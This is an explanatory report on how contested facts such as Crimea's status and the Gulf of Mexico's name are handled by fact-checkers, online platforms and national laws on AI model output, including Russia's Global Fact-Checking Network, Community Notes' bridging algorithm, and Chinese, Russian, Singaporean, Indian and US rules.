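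The UN General Assembly addressed the legal question on 27 March 2014. It voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions and about two dozen states not voting, to affirm Ukraine's territorial integrity "within its internationally recognized borders". It also declared that the referendum of 16 March, "having no validity, cannot form the basis for any alteration of the status" of Crimea. The resolution records the view of most members, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states, and Russia can veto any binding one in the Security Council.

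Under Russian law, by contrast, Crimea is part of Russia. Russia and the Crimean authorities signed an accession treaty on 18 March 2014, and Article 65 of Russia's constitution now lists the Republic of Crimea and the city of Sevastopol among the country's constituent parts. A 2020 amendment forbids giving up Russian territory or calling for it. A Russian official who says that Crimea is Russian is therefore stating domestic law correctly, and so is a Ukrainian official who says that it is Ukrainian, because Ukraine's constitution also lists Crimea as part of the country.

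Russia argues that Crimeans exercised a right to self-determination, as Kosovo did when it declared independence from Serbia in 2008. The International Court of Justice advised in 2010 that Kosovo's declaration did not violate international law, but the judges were not asked about one state absorbing part of another. The ballot paper in Crimea also offered no option to keep the region's existing status. The official figures, 97% in favour of joining Russia on a turnout of 83%, are doubtful too. A member of the Kremlin's human rights council reported estimates of 50% to 60% in favour on a turnout of 30% to 50%.

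International opinion on Crimea has changed since 2014, but more on how to respond than on the law. In February 2025 the General Assembly reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity in a resolution about the war as a whole, by 93 votes to 18 with 65 abstentions. The United States voted against it. A draft American peace plan that became public in November 2025 proposed recognising Crimea as "de facto" Russian. The term describes who governs in practice, so even that proposal did not accept Russia's legal claim.

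### The Gulf of Mexico

The dispute over the Gulf of Mexico is about its name, not territory. On 20 January 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the interior secretary to rename it the "Gulf of America". The order defines the area as "the U.S. Continental Shelf" from Texas to Florida, "extending to the seaward boundary with Mexico and Cuba", which covers only the American part of the sea. But it also tells the secretary to remove every reference to the Gulf of Mexico from the federal database of place names, which appears to extend the new name to the whole sea.

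Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, replied that the sea remained the Gulf of Mexico for her country and the rest of the world, and later said that the US order renaming it could apply only to the American continental shelf. No international body can impose a name. The International Hydrographic Organization, which coordinates how the seas are charted, used "Gulf of Mexico" in its 1953 list of sea limits, but governments are free to use other names. Map companies had to choose which label to show in each country.

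The Associated Press, an American news agency with customers around the world, adopted a rule that would suit an AI model too. It kept "Gulf of Mexico" while acknowledging Trump's new name, "Gulf of America", because other countries share the sea and do not have to follow his order. But it accepted his change of Denali, a mountain in Alaska, back to Mount McKinley, because the mountain is entirely within the United States. The White House then restricted the agency's access to presidential events. In April 2025 a judge ordered the White House to restore that access, but in June an appeals panel suspended most of the order.

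Anyone can check that the US government calls the sea the Gulf of America. There is no further fact about whether that is its "real" name, because a name is only what people and institutions agree to use.

### The Global Fact-Checking Network

Two organisations close to the Kremlin, the state news agency TASS and a nonprofit called ANO Dialog, announced the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN) in Moscow in November 2024. Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, presented its website on 9 April 2025. Its initials differ by one letter from those of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN). The European Union had already sanctioned ANO Dialog in 2023 for spreading disinformation and running War on Fakes, according to *Fact check* (2025) by DW, Germany's international broadcaster.

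The GFCN says its mission is to "improve the quality and objectivity of information at the national ...". Zakharova called it a "global civic initiative" against the West's "biased pseudo-fact-checking". Vladimir Tabak, the head of ANO Dialog, said he wanted to unite fact-checkers "around those who share our views and values", as quoted in EDMO's *Putin’s new plan to undermine fact-checking*, an article by the Italian fact-checker Facta. The IFCN and its European counterpart require non-partisanship, which is hard to reconcile with choosing members for their views.

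The GFCN's rules are looser in other ways. Rosauro (2025), writing for the Brazilian fact-checker Lupa, found that it sets no criteria for citing sources, admits private individuals and treats fact-checking as a matter of national sovereignty. Of the 60 items on its site in August 2025, only 19 were fact-checks. Seventeen attacked the European Union, and the 60 items included at least 95 criticisms of news outlets and platforms. Anastasovska, in *Imitation or disinformation*, reports that Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, analysed 39 articles and found that at least 15 mainly promoted the network and its members.

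The GFCN reviewed a verdict by Maldita, a Spanish IFCN member, so their verdicts can be compared directly. In February 2025 Trump said that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had an approval rating of 4%. Maldita rated this false, citing a telephone poll from that month by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, which found that 57% of Ukrainians trusted Zelensky. On 5 May the GFCN replied that such polls are "neither anonymous, secure, nor representative" and so could not refute Trump. Rosauro notes that the GFCN offered no survey of its own.

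The GFCN is partly right, since wartime telephone polls miss most people in occupied areas and many refugees, and some respondents may not tell a stranger what they think of the president. But more than nine in ten of the people who said they trusted Zelensky would have had to be lying for the true figure among those polled to be 4%. The GFCN also reversed the burden of proof. Trump gave no source for the number, and doubts about a poll that contradicts his claim are not evidence for it and would justify a rating of "unproven" at most.

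DW found plainer errors. A GFCN article on Romania's elections claimed that a 2024 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, showed that only 22% of Romanians supported aid to refugees and only 14% backed the EU's actions on Ukraine. DW looked up the survey and found much higher support. Another article named the Soros family as the "shadow organizer" of protests in the United States. Its evidence was that two of the groups involved had once received money from the Open Society Foundations. The grants were for the groups' general work, and the article left out the other organisers.

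Some GFCN verdicts depend on not saying whose law they apply. In May 2025 a GFCN contributor wrote that the seizure of civilians' flats in Mariupol, a Ukrainian city under Russian occupation, was "legal". Anastasovska reports that the article mentioned neither the occupation nor the forced displacement of residents. Russian rules may well permit the seizures, but readers needed to know that the contributor was applying Russian rules.

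The network rejects the criticism as politically motivated. Alexandre Guerreiro, a Portuguese lawyer and GFCN member, told Lupa that propaganda starts from an answer, whereas the GFCN starts from a question. He challenged critics to identify publications and show what in them is untrue. That is a fair test, and DW had already done this two months before Lupa's count, when it checked the Eurobarometer figures. One false article doesn't show that the others are false, so someone who retrieves a GFCN article still has to check its sources. The lack of citation rules makes this harder.

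### Other state-run fact-checkers

Russia also supports projects that recruit the public. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Coronafake asked users to report news that contradicted official accounts, including death counts, and Lapsha.Media lets users submit suspected fakes. Asmolov (2026) describes both projects in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* and treats them as instruments of information control, but cautions that outsiders can't easily measure how many people take part. The head of TASS has said that the GFCN uses AI to identify false information, which Asmolov takes as a statement of intent rather than proof of a working system.

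In Iran, fact-checkers associated with the government correctly pointed out that AI had altered some images of protests, then presented this as evidence that the protests were staged, according to Asmolov. A model that checked only the claim about the images would rate it correct and might also repeat the false claim that the protests were staged.

Some verdicts from state-run fact-checkers can still be useful. India's Press Information Bureau, for example, checks claims about the central government. It is well placed to say whether a ministry issued a particular circular, but its verdict on whether the ministry's policy worked is closer to a denial by an interested party than to a fact-check.

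### Who pays the established networks

Russian officials and some other critics complain that the established networks are Western institutions that depend on Western money. Much of this is accurate. The IFCN is part of an American institute, and its early funders included Google, the Open Society Foundations and the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress finances. In 2022 Google and YouTube gave it $13.2 million for grants to fact-checkers. The article from EDMO, a research network on disinformation, acknowledges that membership of the IFCN or the European network gives access to work for the big platforms and to public grants. Several of the GFCN's critics have similar ties. The German state funds DW, and the European Union, which the GFCN often criticises, funds EDMO.

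The established networks reply that a fact-checker should be judged by whether it can contradict those who pay or govern it. "Journalists must be free to publish findings that contradict the government," the IFCN's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, told DW, adding that she was "highly dubious" that the Russian project allowed this. The IFCN also requires members to disclose their funding, while Anastasovska reports that the GFCN is not transparent about its own. The Zelensky case supports Holan, because Maldita, a member of the supposedly pro-American network, contradicted the American president, and the Russian network defended him.

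This is a better answer to the charge that funders dictate verdicts than to the worry that they influence which claims get checked. A fact-checker that depends on payments from a social media company has a reason to focus on claims that circulate on its platform, and a grant for countering Russian disinformation pays for checks of Russian claims. Each verdict may be sound even though the collection as a whole covers few of the falsehoods that no funder cares about. A model that searches the collection will find no verdict on the missing ones and could easily mistake that for a sign that nobody disputes them.

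## What online platforms did when countries disagreed

Mapping, video and social media companies had to handle these disputes years before AI models did. Some showed different content in different countries. Others based their rules on the advice of named authorities, paid fact-checkers to judge posts, or let users write corrections.

### A different version for each country

On 10 February 2025 Google Maps began using three labels for the sea that President Trump had renamed. Users in the United States see "Gulf of America", users in Mexico see "Gulf of Mexico", and everyone else sees "Gulf of Mexico (Gulf of America)". Google says it shows users in each country that country's official name and shows everyone else both names. It infers a user's country from signals such as the phone's SIM card and network.

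Since 2014, Google Maps has drawn Crimea's border differently depending on where the user is. Users in Russia see a solid international border between the peninsula and the rest of Ukraine, users in Ukraine see none, and most others see the dashed line Google uses for disputed boundaries.

Showing each country a local version works better for names than for borders. "Gulf of America" is an accurate label for what the US government calls the sea. A solid line north of Crimea, however, presents Russia's legal claim as undisputed, and nothing on the map tells Russian users that a neighbouring country's version looks different. Local versions don't always satisfy the governments that get them, either. Mexico got one but still sued Google in 2025 over the label shown to Americans.

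Since 2012, when it was called Twitter, X has withheld some posts and accounts in individual countries while leaving them visible elsewhere. In May 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, the Indian government ordered X to block more than 8,000 accounts, including some that belonged to international news organisations. X complained that the government had supplied no evidence for many of them, but it complied and withheld the accounts only in India. Users in India who open a withheld account see a notice, so they know that something is missing.

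### YouTube's choice of health authority

In April 2020 Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, told CNN that "anything that would go against World Health Organization recommendations" would break its rules, according to Gigafact. That month the CDC was recommending cloth face coverings in public, while WHO said the evidence did not support wide mask use by healthy people. Taken literally, Wojcicki's rule banned videos that repeated the CDC's advice. YouTube does not seem to have enforced it that way, and WHO began recommending masks in June. In August 2021 YouTube suspended Rand Paul, a US senator, for a week over a video in which he said that most masks don't work.

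An earlier version of YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* banned harmful misinformation that contradicted the guidance of local health authorities "or" WHO. Read literally, the rule banned both sides of a disagreement between them. If a national agency called a treatment safe and WHO called it dangerous, a video praising the treatment would contradict WHO, and a video warning against it would contradict the national agency.

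YouTube's 2021 vaccine rule covered vaccines that both local health authorities and WHO had confirmed as safe and effective, according to the company statement quoted in Blaze Media's *YouTube announces new ban on vaccine misinformation*. If either authority withdrew its confirmation, the rule would no longer cover that vaccine, and false claims about it could stay up.

YouTube's current policy no longer mentions WHO and refers only to "local health authority" guidance. This removes the contradiction within any one country, but the same video can break the rule in one country and comply with it in another. The policy does not specify whether "local" refers to the uploader's country or the viewer's.

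The CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism makes it awkward for YouTube to rely on local health authorities. YouTube still lists "claims that the MMR vaccine causes autism" as an example of banned content, and the CDC hasn't made that claim. But an American doctor who says in a video that vaccines do not cause autism now contradicts the CDC. YouTube would be unlikely to remove the video, because the policy applies only to content that poses "a serious risk of egregious harm". In that case, YouTube's own judgement of the harm would decide the outcome, rather than the CDC's guidance.

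CBS News reports that YouTube retired its separate COVID-19 rules in 2024. In September 2025, YouTube offered creators banned under those rules a way to return. Its broader medical policy remains in force.

### Facebook's ban on one claim about COVID-19

On 8 February 2021, after consulting WHO and other health bodies, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was man-made to the list of falsehoods it removed. A day later, a joint team of WHO and Chinese experts in Wuhan called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely". But in March WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses remained open, and 18 scientists argued in *Science* in mid-May that an accidental release was still a viable explanation. PolitiFact withdrew its 2020 "pants on fire" verdict on a virologist's claim that the virus came from a laboratory. On 26 May President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to report on the virus's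 origin, and the same day Facebook stopped removing the claim that it was man-made.

The banned claim, that the virus was man-made, may well be false. Most US intelligence agencies concluded in August 2021, with low confidence, that it had not been genetically engineered. But a natural virus can also escape from a laboratory, and a ban on the "man-made" claim could easily be applied to people who were suggesting only that. Governments still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. The CIA has leaned towards a laboratory origin since January 2025, again with low confidence, and China rejects the idea. WHO's advisers said in June 2025 that the evidence favoured spread from animals but that they could not rule out a leak.

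Facebook mistakenly treated an open question as settled, and removing posts made the mistake worse because it also removed any arguments people had given for their view. In June 2023 its parent company, Meta, limited its remaining COVID-19 rules to countries that still had a declared health emergency.

### Meta's contracted fact-checkers

Facebook itself made the rule behind such removals, though critics of Meta's fact-checking often blame the fact-checkers. Under the contracts, which date from December 2016, fact-checkers rate posts and Meta decides what to do about them, as fact-checkers stressed to Michigan Public (2025). Meta adds a notice to posts rated "false", "altered" or "partly false", and may show them to fewer people. Partners must belong to the IFCN or its European counterpart. By 2024 the programme covered more than 110 countries, according to *Fact-Checking Role Performances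 and Problematic Covid-19 Vaccine Content* (Riedlinger, Montaña-Niño and colleagues, 2024).

The programme exempts politicians' own statements, which start many of the disputes between countries. A partner could have rated an ordinary user's post claiming that paracetamol causes autism, but not the same claim from Trump. Riedlinger and colleagues interviewed staff at six of Meta's partners in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, who said they prioritised claims by powerful people. Yet few of the six organisations' 2021 Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines checked politicians, news media or health professionals. Most explained the vaccines or debunked rumours from ordinary users. Partners can still check politicians on their own websites, but Meta doesn't pay for that work or act on it.

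On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the programme would end in the United States, calling fact-checkers "too politically biased". It closed there that April. In *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025), Meta promised to keep fact-checking in each country outside the United States until user-written notes started there. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, confirmed in January 2026 that Meta had renewed many foreign contracts to the end of the year, often for significantly less money.

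On 9 September 2026 Meta said it was testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries, from Mexico to Argentina, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). During the test, users can't see the notes and the fact-checkers continue their work. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) reports that once Meta is confident in the product, it plans to publish the notes and begin "transitioning our third-party fact checking program". Meta has given no date for either step.

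A working paper from Sciences Po, a university in Paris, suggests that false stories could spread further in these countries without fact-checking. One of its authors worked for 18 months as a fact-checker at the French news agency AFP and recorded 944 false stories. Those that AFP checked later reached fewer people on Facebook than similar stories it did not check. Indicator reports that users' behaviour may explain part of the drop. The comparison is imperfect because AFP sometimes skipped stories for lack of firm evidence, and such stories may spread differently anyway.

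### How Community Notes chooses what to publish

Community Notes began on Twitter (now X) in 2021. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X publishes a note only when raters who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. This method, known as bridging, keeps the larger political camp from winning every time, as it would under a simple majority vote.

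The algorithm has no information about anyone's politics. It predicts each rating from a formula, which Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, set out:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The rater intercept measures how generously a person rates notes in general. The two viewpoint factors place the rater and the note on a line with zero in the middle. The product of these factors raises the predicted rating if rater and note are on the same side of zero, and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. Software adjusts all these numbers until the predictions match the real ratings as closely as possible. The note intercept is the approval that shared viewpoint doesn't explain, and X bases its decision mainly on this number.

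Suppose 100 people rate two notes, the overall mean is 0.2, and every rater intercept is 0. Eighty raters have a viewpoint of +1 and twenty have a viewpoint of −1.

| | Helpful ratings, +1 camp | Helpful ratings, −1 camp | Total | Note's viewpoint | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Note B | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0 | 0.55 |

For Note A, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 in the first camp and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 in the second, exactly matching the ratings. For Note B, it gives 0.2 + 0.55 = 0.75 in both camps. Note A would win a vote, but Note B has the higher intercept, 0.55 compared with 0.3. X's published code has used a threshold of about 0.40 for its main model, so only Note B would appear.

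The real calculation also penalises large numbers, to avoid drawing strong conclusions from a few ratings. In Andreou and Sirivianos' reconstruction, which follows X's code, the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoints. Approval is therefore attributed to a shared viewpoint where possible, and a note needs approval from both camps to get a high intercept.

### Notes across countries and languages

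A high intercept shows agreement among the people who rated the note, and the algorithm divides them into camps along whichever line best explains their past ratings. In most places that line seems to be domestic politics. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti that found X's viewpoint factor matches the left–right divide in 13 countries. That finding is about bridging within countries, but a dispute between two countries needs raters from both, and Russia has blocked X since March 2022. A note on Crimea could satisfy the American left and right even if hardly anyone in Russia had rated it.

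A single line may also be too few to describe how raters disagree. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings, they found a second division, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also barely divided them on this second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But disputes over paracetamol and vaccines are partly about whether to trust health agencies, so notes that cite an agency probably often divide raters in this way.

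The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, worries that two large groups that agree on little else may share a prejudice against a minority, and that their agreement would then count as the cross-group support a note needs to be published. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* mentions some evidence of this from India, where religion, caste and language cut across party lines, but the Board says it's hard to know how far the example generalises. In March 2026 it advised Meta to leave countries with repressive governments, organised disinformation networks or protracted conflicts out of the expansion. The IFCN says the Latin American test ignores this advice, and it points to Nicaragua, El Salvador, Ecuador and Venezuela.

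A note's language also affects whether X publishes it, mostly because small languages have few raters. X uses several versions of its algorithm, including some for newer regions and for languages other than English, which *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) describes as designed to make publication easier there. The same study examined 671,358 notes written between September 2024 and June 2025 and found strong participation in some languages and very little in others. In Andreou and Sirivianos' data, X publishes 10.85% of notes worldwide and 7.76% of those in Greek. When Andreou and Sirivianos compared notes with similar numbers of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, and of the languages they examined only Hindi stayed below the global rate. The rule therefore seems to treat languages fairly evenly, but a Greek note that attracts too few raters still goes unpublished.

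Even in English, most proposed notes are never published. The Oversight Board cites a finding that X published 8.3% of proposed notes between 2021 and January 2025, after an average of 26 hours. Meta reported about 6% for its own programme. During the 2024 riots in Southport, England, five prominent accounts spreading false information published 1,060 posts, one of which received a note.

Notes miss many of the claims that fact-checkers consider important. Indicator looked at posts that AFP's US bureau had checked since April 2025 and found notes on 20.5% of those on X but only 3.0% of those on Instagram. Meta says in reply that notes now label twice as many American posts a day as fact-checkers used to. Both can be true if the volunteers pick different targets, as they did in an earlier study. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (Pilarski, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2023) compared 25,912 notes from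 Twitter's American pilot with 52,505 replies in which users had linked to a professional fact-check. The two groups rarely addressed the same post, but when they did they mostly agreed.

Volunteers who write notes also rely on the professional fact-checks that notes are meant to replace. Stewart and colleagues cite a report by the Spanish fact-checker Maldita, which found that 12% of notes citing a professional fact-check were published, compared with 8.3% of all notes. About three quarters of the IFCN's members received money from Meta in 2024. If those payments stop and some of these members close, volunteers in languages with a single fact-checker may have no fact-checks to cite.

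### What an AI model can borrow

All these methods deal with what other people have written, so a platform can label a post, hide it or leave it alone without stating its own view. Facebook deleted posts claiming the virus was man-made without having to tell users where it came from. A model asked about the virus's origin in March 2021 had to write an answer, but it could express degrees of confidence, which is impossible under a rule that only removes posts or leaves them up. It could have said that the origin was unknown and that most virologists doubted the virus was engineered, and that answer would still have been accurate after the events of May.

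A model can easily adapt Google's bracketed label for the Gulf by giving both names in one sentence. The dashed line around Crimea is harder to put into words. "Crimea is disputed" is accurate but leaves out who governs it and how most states have voted. Copying the solid border on Google's Russian map would be worse, because the same model would tell a user in Moscow that Crimea is Russian and a user in Kyiv that it is Ukrainian.

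A rule like YouTube's would also have a greater effect in a model than on a video site. When YouTube bans videos that contradict a health authority, the remaining videos can still present many different views. A model that follows the authority repeats its position to every user, so a change like the CDC's would alter all the model's answers on the subject at once. The developer would need to decide in advance which authority applies to each user and what the model should do when two authorities conflict.

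Community Notes can work while publishing only about one in ten proposed notes, because a post without a note looks like any other post. A model that answered one contested question in ten would not be useful, and users would see each refusal. Developers could still use bridging before release, by asking raters who usually disagree to compare draft answers and training the model on those that both sides find helpful. This would reward fair wording, but raters on both sides can make the same mistake, so someone would have to check the facts separately. X already lets AI systems write notes, but human raters decide whether anyone else sees them. In an ordinary chat, the user sees the model's answer before anyone has rated it.

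## What national laws require of AI models, and what developers promise

On 9 July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked access in Turkey to about 50 posts by Grok, the AI model that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X. Prosecutors said that Grok, answering users in Turkish, had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk, and religious values, and they opened a criminal investigation. Insulting the president carries one to four years in prison. The order covered only those posts, and people in Turkey could still use Grok, though many headlines described a ban. No charges against xAI appear to have followed.

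In France, the problem was a factual claim. In November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were for disinfection against typhus, a common Holocaust denial argument. Grok later posted a correction. Government ministers and two rights groups reported the original post, and the Paris prosecutor added it to an existing investigation of X. In February 2026, investigators searched X's Paris office and summoned Musk for an interview. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the post was a crime.

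The Turkish order concerned insults, which can't be checked against evidence, so it settled no factual dispute. The French law does address a factual question, and it takes the side the evidence supports. Other laws go further in controlling a model's answers, by requiring it to conform to state values, attaching a government's correction, or making government contracts depend on how it behaves.

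| Law | In force | Whom it binds | Effect on an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, press law, article 24 bis | July 1990 | Anyone speaking publicly | Prohibits a statement |
| Germany, Criminal Code, section 130(3) | December 1994 | Anyone speaking publicly | Prohibits a statement |
| Singapore, online falsehoods law | October 2019 | People who post, and internet companies | Adds a correction |
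| China, generative AI measures | August 2023 | Services open to the public in mainland China | Requires state values |
| United States, order on "unbiased" AI | July 2025 | Federal agencies and, by contract, their suppliers | Sets conditions for purchase |
| Russia, AI law | September 2026; model requirements from March 2027 | Developers of "sovereign" and "national" models | Requires state values |

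### Laws that prohibit a statement

German law punishes anyone who "publicly or in a meeting" approves of, denies or downplays Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the public peace, with a maximum of five years in prison. In France, disputing the existence of crimes against humanity as the 1945 Nuremberg charter defined them can lead to up to a year in prison and a fine of €45,000.

Neither law mentions software. A prosecutor would have to attribute the model's words to a person or company and probably prove some form of intent, which is hard when nobody chose the words. Both laws also concern public statements, so they may not cover a private answer from ChatGPT to one user, though they would cover the same sentence posted by Grok on X.

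Civil courts have an easier task because they don't always have to consider intent. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok posted that taxpayers' money funded Campact, a German campaign group. Campact said this was false. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement and ordered the company not to repeat it. Campact did not have to show that anyone at xAI had meant to mislead.

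A model that describes the Holocaust accurately complies with the German and French laws without a local version. Crimea is harder because Ukrainian and Russian laws conflict. Since March 2022, Ukraine has punished people who justify Russia's aggression or deny that part of Ukraine is temporarily occupied. Russia has punished public calls to violate its territorial integrity since May 2014, and it counts Crimea as its territory. A model that told users everywhere that Crimea was lawfully Russian could break the Ukrainian law, and one that urged Russia to return Crimea could break the Russian law. An answer that says who governs Crimea, what each country's constitution provides and how the UN General Assembly voted probably breaks neither, although Russian courts have read such laws broadly.

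### China's test questions

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites separatism, damages the country's image or spreads harmful false information. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies and researchers who develop a model without offering it to that public.

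A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these broad duties into a test. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and largely follows a technical document from February 2024. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but a public chatbot normally has to register with the regulator, so developers have good reason to meet it. They prepare three sets of questions and sample from each:

| Questions | Minimum in the set | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
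|---|---|---|---|
| General safety questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to the 1,000 general questions and still pass. The last set matters more here, because its questions have to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and a model that refuses more than 15 of 300 fails. A developer therefore can't pass by making the model avoid politics altogether, since the model has to give acceptable answers on many subjects.

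The general questions cover 31 risks. Eight concern state values, and the developer needs at least 50 questions on each, or 400 in total. Only two concern accuracy and reliability. The recommended minimum for these is 20 questions each, and they apply mainly to specialised services such as medical information. A wrong answer about paracetamol would therefore have little effect on a general chatbot's test result.

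Chinese courts have also been lenient about ordinary errors. A man sued a developer after its chatbot gave him false information about a university campus and then promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim in a ruling that became public in January 2026. It held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company and that the company had taken reasonable care.

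### Russia's values check

Federal Law No. 243-FZ, which President Putin signed on 26 July 2026, regulates large general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). According to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), the general provisions took effect on 1 September, and the duties for developers of "sovereign" and "national" models start on 1 March 2027. A Russian developer must carry out every stage of building a sovereign model itself, while a national model can use foreign components under an open licence. Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* cites an industry source who expected Sberbank's model to qualify as sovereign and Yandex's as national.

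Both kinds must comply with Russian legislation and with what Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) translates as "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". An earlier draft covered the whole AI market and divided liability among developers, operators and others, but parliament dropped those parts. The authorities have not yet set penalties for breaking the new law.

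Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko has said that AI models must fully comply with Russian law and traditional values, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026). But Antipov (2026), in *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности ради господдержки*, reports that only models seeking one of the two statuses have to pass the values check. In return, their developers can get advantages in public procurement, access to government data and priority in some sectors, likely starting with education and public services.

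Foreign models remain legal (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*), but from March 2027 the government can reserve some uses for sovereign and national models. In November the digital ministry named four areas where it wants to make Russian AI compulsory (Antipov, 2026, *Российский ИИ по обязанности. Минцифры назвало четыре сферы, где хочет ужесточить правила*). Models already working in a reserved area by March 2027 can stay until September 2032 if their data remain in Russia. A developer who never applies for sovereign or national status could therefore lose customers later.

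TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) describes the ministry's draft rules for the check. The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would do the testing at the state's expense. Developers would disclose the model's architecture and size, prove that its servers are in Russia, and give the institute unlimited access to the model. The institute would then compare the model's answers with reference data, partly with other AI models as graders. It would update and publish the test tasks no more than once a year. The rules would take effect on 1 March 2027.

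In the summer, officials and industry had discussed a different scheme, in which several accredited laboratories would examine developers' own test results and try to trick the models into breaking their restrictions. The values come from an existing presidential decree, No. 809. Antipov says the main unsolved problem is how to turn ideas such as justice and historical memory into measurable criteria. Until someone writes the reference answers, nobody can say whether a model would fail for describing the 2014 referendum in Crimea as invalid. But the check also covers Russian legislation, under which Crimea is part of Russia, so a plain statement that it is not would be risky.

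The law creates a test and leaves developers to decide how to pass it. *Sovereign Intelligence*, by the Ukrainian advocacy group Ukraine Crisis Media Center, therefore goes too far when it argues that the law programs AI "at the mathematical level" to reject information that contradicts state policy. It also reports that Sberbank's GigaChat and YandexGPT evade questions about Crimea, but gives no details of the tests behind this finding. According to the same paper, former president Dmitry Medvedev and other officials have criticised Russian models as unpatriotic. If the graders share that view, evasion may no longer be enough to pass, and models would have to affirm that Crimea is Russian.

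### Corrections written by a minister

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act took effect on 2 October 2019. A minister who considers an online statement false, and thinks it is in the public interest to act, can order the person who made it to publish a correction in terms set out in the order. The original statement can usually stay up beside the correction, which links to a government page. The person can receive an order even if they had no reason to doubt the statement, and must comply before appealing. They appeal first to the minister and then to the High Court.

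Under the Act, a statement counts as communicated once it reaches a single internet user in Singapore, so even a private chatbot answer could qualify. No minister appears to have issued an order over one. Such an order would be awkward to enforce because, unlike a fixed post, a model's answer is written anew each time. The developer would have to recognise every version of the false statement and attach the notice to each.

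A correction of this kind informs readers better than a deletion does, because they can compare the original with the minister's reply and know which words came from the government. But the minister can be wrong, and a correction looks the same whether or not the evidence supports it.

India tried to give a government body similar power over platforms, but a court stopped it. In April 2023 the government amended its internet rules to require platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep users from sharing information about the central government's business that an official fact-check unit had identified as "fake or false or misleading". A platform that ignored the unit risked losing its legal protection from liability for users' posts. Kunal Kamra, a political comedian, and organisations representing journalists and magazines challenged the amendment.

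Two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed in January 2024 about whether the amendment was constitutional. In March the government appointed the Press Information Bureau's fact-checkers under the amendment, and the Supreme Court suspended the appointment a day later. In September a third High Court judge, Atul Chandurkar, broke the tie and held that the amendment violated the constitution. He found the words "fake or false or misleading" too vague and saw no reason to treat statements about the government differently online and in print. The bureau still publishes fact-checks, but platforms don't have to act on them.

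The ruling protects AI models only indirectly, because it concerned users' posts. India's constitution guarantees free speech only to citizens, so a foreign developer might have to rely on Indian users' right to receive information. Officials can also apply pressure without a fact-check unit. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. A minister said publicly that the answer broke India's internet rules and criminal law. Google said it had acted quickly to address the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on current events. On 1 March the government told platforms to get permission before releasing unreliable AI models, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later. No prosecution appears to have followed.

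### Conditions on what the US government buys

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies not to buy AI models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (quoted in Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*). Under the first of the order's two principles, "truth-seeking", models must prioritise accuracy and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Under the second, "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

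The White House budget office issued guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Contracts must require suppliers to comply with the two principles. Agencies must also obtain basic documents about the model and give users a way to report biased answers. If a supplier breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

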